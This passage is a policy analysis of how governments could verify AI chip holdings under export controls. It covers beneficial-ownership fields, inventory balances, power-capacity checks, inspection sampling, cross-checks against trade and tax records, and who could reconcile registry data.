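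Identifying a company's country by its parent company can give a different answer from identifying it by its beneficial owner. For example, a Singaporean company owned directly by someone in Shanghai has a Chinese beneficial owner but no Chinese parent company. A company's headquarters can also be ambiguous if it is incorporated in one place, listed in another and managed from a third. Yuxing is an easy case because US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China.

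Registrars then have to rely on other governments for proof. They can demand papers from a company that wants to register a site, but not from the foreign shareholders of the company that owns its parent. American records may not provide this proof either, because in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their beneficial owners. In Megaspeed's case, Singapore needed a police inquiry to establish the founder's role.

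Honest companies may also report outdated ownership without knowing it. If investors sell a holding company two levels above the subsidiary that owns the chips, nobody has to tell the subsidiary. Its managers could in good faith sign a declaration that had been false for a month. The registry could also require the buyer to report the sale, but a foreign buyer might not know the registry exists.

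These problems are a reason to record how the registrar established each answer. "Parent confirmed from a stock exchange filing in October" is much better evidence than "company's own statement", and an official with limited time could start by checking the large holdings whose ownership is supported only by such a statement.

### How to test the ownership fields

Little direct evidence exists yet on how well ownership fields would work for AI chips, but a government could get some before it built a full registry. It could give registrars the incorporation papers of RiCloud, Aivres and a few dozen other companies whose owners investigators have already traced, mixed with those of ordinary companies and with the famous names removed. It could then measure how many owners the registrars identified, how long they spent on each company, and how many innocent companies they flagged.

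Once a registry was running, investigators could pick entries at random and trace the owners independently. If they checked 200 entries and the true error rate was 10%, they would expect to find about 20 mistakes, and their estimate of the error rate would usually be within about four percentage points. They should also examine the largest holdings separately, because listing the wrong owner for a site with 100,000 chips would be a serious error even if the entries for small companies were mostly correct.

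Public takeovers would show how quickly the registry is updated. The date of a sale such as SpaceX's purchase of xAI is easy to establish, so anyone with access to the registry could measure how long the entry took to change. Entries would probably take longer to change after private sales.

A better test will be possible in February 2027, when the 90-day period for existing services ends. BIS could then publish how many data centers applied, how much computing power they provide to Chinese companies, and how many of those arrangements it already knew about. If reporters still find large Chinese customers at data centers that never applied, the due diligence that any future ownership field would rely on is not working. Finding few would be encouraging, but the customers may have left, or reporters may have lost access to the trade records they used in 2026.

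## How registry data could be checked against chip records

A facility registry and a chip registry describe the same hardware, so officials can compare them and ask about every difference. Accountants call this reconciliation. It works even if both records contain mistakes, as long as the mistakes are different, because comparing the records won't reveal a mistake that appears in both.

### Balancing arrivals, departures and stock

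The basic comparison starts from a count that officials trust and follows the chips in and out:

unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − scrapped chips − closing count

Nuclear inspectors use the same kind of balance for uranium and plutonium. The table applies it to an invented data center in Malaysia over one calendar year.

| Term | Chips | Best available record | Likely error or delay |
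|---|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 24,000 | Last year's verified count | Chips that arrived before the registry existed |
| Arrivals | 6,000 | Export filings and the site's receiving log | Chips still in transit |
| Departures | 1,500 | Export permits and transfer reports | Moves that nobody reported |
| Scrapped chips | 108 | Destruction certificates and warranty records | Broken chips that someone repairs and resells |
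| Closing count | 27,104 | Inspection or signed replies to pings | Spares and boxed chips that the count left out |
| Unaccounted for | 1,288 | | |

Chips in transit and uncounted spares may explain most of a 1,288-chip gap. Suppose ten racks, with 720 chips, left Taiwan in late December and reached the site in January, so the export filings include them but the closing count doesn't. Suppose another 480 chips are spares in a storeroom that the inspectors skipped. That leaves 88 chips unexplained, or 22 trays, which is more than a full rack. An official should ask the operator to account for those 22 trays by serial number.

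The hardest task in a registry's first year is establishing how many chips each site already has. BIS has the quantities on licence applications and export filings, but Avellar points out that these show cumulative shipments rather than what a site holds now. BIS requires only data centers in the Validated End User program to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. For other sites, officials would have to begin with a physical count. Scher and colleagues would narrow the search for older chips by collecting several years of sales records from chipmakers and distributors, and data on university purchases.

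Arrivals are easier to document, and the November 2026 rule should improve the record in the five countries where advanced chips now need a licence. If the buyer qualifies for the exception for US-headquartered companies, the exporter, reexporter or transferor has to file a report instead, according to Morrison Foerster. Most lawful new arrivals there should be recorded in either a licence or a report, but chips that were already there won't be unless they change hands.

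Departure figures are the least reliable, because a company that diverts chips has no reason to report that they left. Malaysia has required a permit and at least 30 days' notice for exports of high-performance US AI chips since July 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling* (2025). This provides a date and a destination for exports that companies declare honestly. It would not have helped with the servers that Malaysian officers seized in October 2026, because the shipping papers listed the servers as electric components.

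The number of scrapped chips should be small, so an unusually high reported number will stand out. Avellar cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where operators physically replaced about 0.45% of the chips each year. At that rate, the invented site would replace about 108 of its 24,000 chips a year. If it reported scrapping 1,000, officials would want to see destruction certificates. Newer and denser racks may fail at a different rate, so the benchmark would need updating.

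Officials can tell an honest miscount from a loss by looking at later counts. If inspectors overlook 300 chips in December, this year's balance shows 300 too many missing. The low count then becomes next year's opening stock, so if the next count is accurate, the 300 chips reappear as a surplus. Diverted chips produce no such surplus. Officials should therefore add up the results over several years before accusing anyone over a modest gap.

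Totals can also hide errors that cancel out. If 300 registered chips have gone and 300 unregistered ones have taken their place, the balance is zero. Comparing serial numbers avoids this by identifying both the missing chips and the unregistered ones. Chips are easier to account for than plutonium because they are separate, numbered objects, so most gaps come from paperwork and someone can trace each one.

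The same formula works for a whole country, with imports as arrivals and exports as departures. Movements between two registered sites cancel out, so officials don't mistake a transfer from Johor to Kuala Lumpur for a loss. The Megaspeed figures are an incomplete version of this calculation, comparing 136,000 imported chips with the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia saw but leaving out departures and chips in storage.

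Even a perfect balance covers only the sites that officials know about. Avellar writes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relied heavily on facility inspections, which contributed to its failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began to consider a wide range of information about a country's nuclear capabilities. A chip registry reduces this problem if it draws on production records, because a chip that leaves the factory but never appears at any site stays listed as unaccounted for.

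### What a site's power supply can run

Officials can do a rough check before anyone counts a chip. At the 1.9 kilowatts per chip that Lenovo's GB300 rack needs, a site with 40 megawatts for computing can run:

40,000 kilowatts ÷ 1.9 kilowatts ≈ 21,000 chips

If the chip registry shows 30,000 B300s delivered to that address, 9,000 need an explanation. They may be in boxes waiting for power, or in another building that belongs to the same company. Calculating this gap requires both registries, because the facility registry provides the power figure and the chip registry provides the number and models of chips delivered.

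The result depends on which figure officials use for power per rack. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) puts a state-of-the-art rack at 120 kilowatts, which matches the power of Nvidia's earlier GB200 rack.

| Basis for the estimate | Kilowatts per chip | Chips that 40 megawatts can run | Left to explain out of 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120-kilowatt rack | 1.67 | 24,000 | 6,000 |
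| Lenovo's rating for the GB300 rack | 1.9 | 21,000 | 9,000 |
| SemiAnalysis' figure, with networking and cooling | 2.12 | 18,900 | 11,100 |
| Lenovo's peak for the GB300 rack | 2.15 | 18,600 | 11,400 |

By any of these figures, 30,000 B300s would not fit at full power. But operators can set chips to draw less than their rated power, and all 30,000 could run at about 1.3 kilowatts each, only more slowly. The check can therefore justify questioning the operator or visiting the site, but not imposing a penalty.

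Officials also have to know whether the 40 megawatts covers only computing equipment or also cooling and electrical losses. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) cites an Epoch AI finding that AI chips account for about 40% of the power used in AI data centers. Since a B300 alone needs 1.4 kilowatts, that would mean 3.5 kilowatts of total power per chip. If the 40 megawatts is the site's total power, the site might run only about 11,000 to 15,000 B300s, depending on how efficient the building is. An official who assumed it all went to computing equipment could overlook 6,000 or more missing chips.

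Satellite images would usually give too rough an estimate of a site's power for this purpose. With Epoch AI's usual margin of error, a site it estimated at 40 megawatts could have anywhere from 29 to 56, enough for 15,000 to 29,000 B300s. A utility contract or an electrical permit would give a much more precise figure.

Power capacity sets only an upper limit on how many chips a site can run. Officials can't infer anything from a site whose registered chips would use only half its supply, because the building may simply be half empty. Metered consumption can show whether a site is using more power than its registered chips would. For example, 15,000 registered B300s should use about 28 megawatts at most. A steady reading of 38 megawatts would suggest that something else is running there, perhaps 5,000 more chips or ordinary servers unrelated to AI.

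Comparing a power meter's readings with the work that chips are supposed to be doing is much harder than using the readings to count chips. Baker and colleagues list this comparison among their open research problems because it requires predicting how much power a given job should use on a given cluster. Counting chips requires only the chip's maximum power draw, which the manufacturer publishes.

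### How many chips an inspector has to test

An inspector can't test every chip at a site with 20,000, but can test a random sample, using the same formula as for boxed servers. If d of the N chips on the list are missing, the chance of finding at least one missing chip in n random tests is about 1 − (1 − d/N)ⁿ. If 5% are missing, testing 60 random serial numbers gives a 95% chance of finding one. If 0.5% are missing, the inspector needs to test about 600. The sample needed for a 95% chance is roughly three divided by the fraction missing.

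The size of the site hardly matters unless the site is small. Checking sixty serial numbers works about as well for 100,000 chips as for 5,000. At a site with only 1,000 chips, of which five are missing, the inspector would need to check about 450 rather than 600, because each chip found raises the share of missing chips among those left to check.

A government has to decide how large a loss it is willing to overlook before it chooses how many chips to sample. If an inspector checks 60 chips and all are present, the inspector can be fairly confident that less than 5% of the site's chips are missing, but at a site with 20,000 chips that could still be almost 1,000. To detect the loss of one rack of 72 chips from that site with the same confidence, the inspector would need a sample of about 800.

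The sample also has to be random, and the operator shouldn't know it in advance. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a procedure in which inspectors choose chips by their unique identifiers and operators then give them access to those chips. The paper proposes this for detecting tampering, but it would work equally well for a stock check. The paper also recommends short notice and random timing.

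An inspector can learn more by testing one chip in each of many racks than by testing every chip in one, although 72 chips in a single rack are quicker to test than 60 scattered through a building. Diverted chips usually leave in whole trays or racks. If a rack's chips are either all present or all gone, testing all 72 reveals little more than testing one. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing rack when 5% are gone, the inspector would have to visit about 60 racks and test one chip in each.

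An inspector who starts from the registry's list will find only chips that have gone missing. To find chips that should not be there, the inspector has to pick chips from the racks and look up their serial numbers. Financial auditors check stock in both directions for the same reason. Checking sixty chips in each direction would be reasonable for a routine visit.

The formula assumes that the inspector can recognise a missing chip. The alleged use of replica servers in the Super Micro case gives reason to doubt this. If the inspector mistakes substitutes for real chips half the time, the chance of finding a 5% gap with 60 tests falls from 95% to 78%. If the inspector does so every time, the chance is zero, however many tests are run. Avellar would screen chips by serial number, then confirm with signature tests. Inspectors should also look for signs of tampering on the labels and check the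 identity of the company staff who show them around.

Avellar also proposes that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give the holder 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office for inspection. The short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another country before the inspection. To limit disruption, BIS could lend replacements from a reserve stock.

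This seems practical for older servers with removable chips. In a GB300 rack, the smallest unit to send would probably be a tray of four chips, worth about $200,000 based on Epoch AI's figures for construction costs, so a request for 60 trays would send $12 million of equipment to an embassy. Staff there would need secure storage and training to recognise swapped serial numbers. Spreading a few requests across many holders would make more sense than using them to check one site thoroughly.

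### Trade, tax and sales records

The best outside records, such as trade statistics, come from people who had no reason to think about chip tracking. When a server goes from Malaysia to China, both countries should record it. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz for Epoch AI, compares the two countries' figures. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China.

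Smuggled chips can appear in Chinese statistics because, as Epoch AI notes, selling them is legal inside China. An importer therefore has much less to hide from Chinese customs than an exporter has to hide from Malaysian customs.

The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 95,000 chips at the average price of Megaspeed's imports. Smuggled chips can sell for up to twice the manufacturer's price, and if the declared values included that markup, the number would be nearer 47,000. These figures are roughly a fifth and a tenth of the 466,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought to China in those two years. Those shares are plausible, since Malaysia is one of several routes.

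Some of the difference could have innocent causes. Import values often include freight and insurance, which export values leave out, and a shipment in December may arrive in January. Those effects are far too small to explain a sixfold gap. A mismatch in how countries record trade could explain more of it. They often record imports by where the goods were made but exports by where they went first, so a server made in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong could appear in China's figures as an import from Malaysia and in Malaysia's as an export to Hong Kong. Officials can't identify smugglers from the trade figures, but the figures give them good reason to examine individual shipments.

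A third country's export figures can help check the figures for chip arrivals. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* describes Taiwanese data that Lennart Heim, one of Baker's co-authors, noticed. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion worth of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, compared with $402 million a year earlier and $3.4 million in March 2023. If the March 2025 exports were all AI servers at Megaspeed's average price, they would have contained about 55,000 chips and needed roughly 100 megawatts. A facility registry could show whether Malaysia was adding that much capacity. However, the customs category also includes computers that are irrelevant to AI regulation.

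In the Atlantic Council essay, Kit Conklin makes the stronger claim that half of the AI chips shipped to Malaysia in May 2025 ended up in China. A national balance would test this directly, because if the claim is true, half of that month's arrivals should be missing from Malaysian sites. Malaysia may soon do some of this checking itself. In November 2026 a deputy minister told parliament that the government would review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, with help from customs, according to *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026). The new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives Malaysia a reason to be thorough, because the bureau warns that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or new licence requirements.

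Tax invoices are more specific than trade statistics. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* recounts a Bloomberg investigation of Sharetronic, a Chinese company that sells and rents AI servers. Invoice records from China's tax authority show that Sharetronic sold 276 Super Micro servers and 32 Dell servers to a Shenzhen subsidiary for $92 million in May and June 2025. That is about $300,000 per server, a normal price for a server with eight advanced chips.

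The invoices name the server models but not the chips inside. Super Micro lists its model as built for eight H100s or H200s. The Dell model can hold any of several Nvidia, AMD or Intel chips, all under US export controls at the time. Dell says it has no record of the sales, and Sharetronic says its equipment came through legal channels. Without serial numbers, officials couldn't look these servers up in a chip registry. They could ask both manufacturers which customers bought those models in the months before, then ask those customers to show them the servers.

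Adding up invoices could also count the same server more than once. A server that passes from an importer to a dealer, then to a parent company and its subsidiary, appears on three invoices. Officials could avoid this by counting only the first or last sale of each server.

Procurement records, by contrast, can lead to an undercount. The 56 restricted chips that C4ADS traced to Chinese universities and research institutions were worth $1.7 million, but sellers had bundled them into contracts worth millions more. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named, so a contract for "computing equipment" would have added nothing to the total, even if it included H100s.

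Epoch AI's estimates of how many AI chips companies have sold can be compared, on a global scale, with its list of large data centers. Coverage varies a lot depending on what a dataset is designed to include. The Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI data on AI supercomputers through July 2025, which covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of global capacity, and the figures for China were a lower bound.

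This comparison can help judge how complete a list of sites is, but it is too imprecise to find smuggled chips. Smuggled chips account for 3% of the world's computing power, whereas the data center list leaves out about half. Even a 10% error in the sales estimate would be three times as large as everything smuggled. Comparing one company at a time would work better. If a cloud company had bought 200,000 chips and its known sites held 120,000, officials could ask the company where the other 80,000 were.

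### Matching two lists of the same chips

Software can compare two lists of serial numbers in seconds if both use the same kind of number, but often they don't. A bank or customs officer may record a rack's serial number, the repair department a tray's, and the manufacturer each chip's. To match these records, a registry would need a table from the server maker that links every rack to its trays and chips.

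Repairs soon make the table wrong. If operators replace 0.45% of chips a year, a site with 20,000 chips would have 90 new serial numbers by the end of it. If each repair replaces a tray of four chips, the site would have 360 new numbers, or 1.8% of the total. Rack serial numbers would stay the same, so a registry that tracked only racks would show no change.

An inspector who picked 60 serial numbers from a year-old list would have a 66% chance of finding at least one missing, and so failing the site, even if nobody had diverted anything. Merging the repair log into the chip registry before the visit would prevent most of these false alarms, and the server maker's warranty records could confirm that the repairs took place.

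Dates cause similar confusion. Exporters file shipment details before the chips leave, the site logs the chips when they arrive, and the facility registry might not receive the data until the end of the quarter. To be comparable, the two files have to describe the same day. Officials could choose September 30, for example, and ask every company for its stock on that date and a list of chips in transit.

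Legislators can fix differences in units more easily if they think of them early. A facility registry may state capacity in megawatts or H100-equivalents, while customs data are in dollars. Converting 50,000 H100-equivalents into B300s gives about 20,000 chips, but only if every chip at the site is a B300. A registry that required the number of chips of each model would avoid the conversion.

Confidentiality is a harder problem. BIS, the Census Bureau and customs officers can see US export filings, but the government keeps them confidential for commercial and security reasons. A Malaysian facility registry would have its own secrecy rules. Companies would also object to telling a foreign government exactly what their buildings contain. Cryptographers have developed ways for two parties to compare lists and learn only which entries match, and these might suit serial numbers. Scrambling each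 number before sharing it would not be enough, because serial numbers follow patterns, and someone could scramble every likely number and look for matches.

### Two records from one source

The value of a match depends on who wrote the two records. Suppose an official thinks there is a 5% chance that a site's report is false, and the chip registry agrees with the report. If a separate company wrote the chip records, they might agree with a true report 95% of the time and with a false one only 5% of the time. The match then reduces the chance that the report is false to:

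(0.05 × 0.05) ÷ (0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.3%

If the site's operator wrote both, the match would leave the chance at 5%.

Records that seem separate can come from the same source. An importer usually fills in its customs declaration from the seller's invoice, and the seller's export filing relies on the same invoice. If the invoice is wrong, both countries may record the same wrong number of chips. The Malaysian and Chinese trade figures are informative partly because they differ, which suggests that different people described the goods to each government.

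Epoch AI's two smuggling estimates, one based on diversions and the other on the Chinese market, have a mild version of this weakness. They share five cases, which involve only about 9,000 of the 157,000 chips in the diversion estimate. The full overlap may be larger, but nobody can measure it. The Financial Times found more than $1 billion worth of chips on the Chinese market in mid-2025, and some of them could have come from the same servers that prosecutors describe in the Super Micro indictment.

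When judging the records behind a registry, it helps to ask who creates each one and what its creator would lose by getting it wrong. An electricity company bills by the kilowatt-hour, so it has a reason to measure a site's consumption accurately. A server maker wants to know which trays are under warranty, and a lender wants to know that its collateral exists. None of them is checking on behalf of an export control agency, and a single company is unlikely to control all three.

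### Who could hold both files

BIS is the obvious candidate to check records for US export controls, because it already has the licences and can see the export filings. Avellar suggests that it build an online platform where companies upload their documents and software cross-checks them. The software would flag customers whose purchases had passed a reporting threshold without a background check, as well as reports filed for the wrong facility. BIS staff would then review the riskiest cases. But BIS has outdated technology, and it has no right to see another country's facility registry unless that government agrees.

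Nvidia could do part of the comparison sooner. It knows which chips it made, and its Fleet Intelligence software shows where many of them are running, but it doesn't know every final buyer. Avellar describes three large distributors and a more scattered network of resellers around the world. Under current US rules, Nvidia and the server makers aren't responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells a chip on, unless they knew that company intended to divert it, so they have little reason to look hard for gaps in their own sales.

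Independent auditors would have fewer conflicts of interest. Under Avellar's proposal, BIS would accredit them and give them secure access to the export filings they need. No such accreditation system exists yet. An auditor that depends on an exporter for repeat business may still be slow to report a missing rack. BIS could reduce this risk by choosing the auditor for each site and paying it from a common fund.

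Conklin recommends a partnership between BIS, a semiconductor company and a trusted third party as monitor. To reconcile the records, the third party could take the full lists from both sides and report only the mismatches. BIS would learn that 88 chips were missing from a site without seeing records of the other 27,000, and the host government would keep control of its own registry. This looks like the most realistic arrangement for a country such as Malaysia, which has to satisfy the United States but would probably not want to hand over a full inventory of its data centers.

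Together, the files would reveal where the world's most valuable computers are, so whoever holds the files would be an attractive target for spies and thieves. The monitor could limit the damage from a breach by deleting matched entries after each comparison and keeping only the unresolved ones.

### How many inspections BIS can make

Comparing the registry with chip records would raise more questions than BIS could answer with the one export control officer it had for Southeast Asia in 2025. Conklin's figure of less than 1% of goods inspected is for controlled goods in general. BIS does not appear to publish a separate count of end-use checks on AI chips, which would better show how likely inspectors are to check a diverted server.

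By a rough calculation, one officer could make about 50 visits a year if each tested a sample of 60 chips. If each chip takes five minutes to find and test, that sample takes five hours, and the visit would take a week with travel and a report. A sample of 600 takes 50 hours, so each visit would take at least two weeks. The officer could then make only about 25 a year, spread across Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and the rest of the region.

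The Trump administration has requested $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027, enough for the larger staff described earlier, but Avellar doubts that this would close the gap. Some cheaper checks could let BIS do more with its budget. Avellar rates the main options as follows, based on judgement rather than tests.

| Method | How well it would detect violations | Access to the company |
|---|---|---|
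| Checking export documents | Low | Not invasive |
| Live or fixed-camera video inspection | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Pings from landmark servers | High | Not invasive |
| Random requests to return chips | High | Relatively invasive |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive |

Video would let one officer inspect several sites in a day. The company's staff could carry a camera through the building while the officer told them which racks to open. The main danger is that AI can now generate convincing live video, so the officer would need to give unpredictable instructions, such as asking someone to hold up a code. Two fixed cameras that film each other would make tampering harder.

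Suppliers already visit some sites themselves. In one case that Epoch AI includes in its smuggling estimate, a $120 million order was so large that Nvidia staff had to inspect the site to make sure the equipment was properly installed. A visit like that could double as a stock check if the staff brought a list of serial numbers and sent the results to BIS.

With only about 50 visits a year, BIS could rank sites by the number of chips still unaccounted for after software had excluded those under repair, kept as spares or in transit, then send the officer to the sites with the most. It should keep perhaps ten visits for sites chosen at random, because otherwise a company whose false records balanced perfectly would never receive one.
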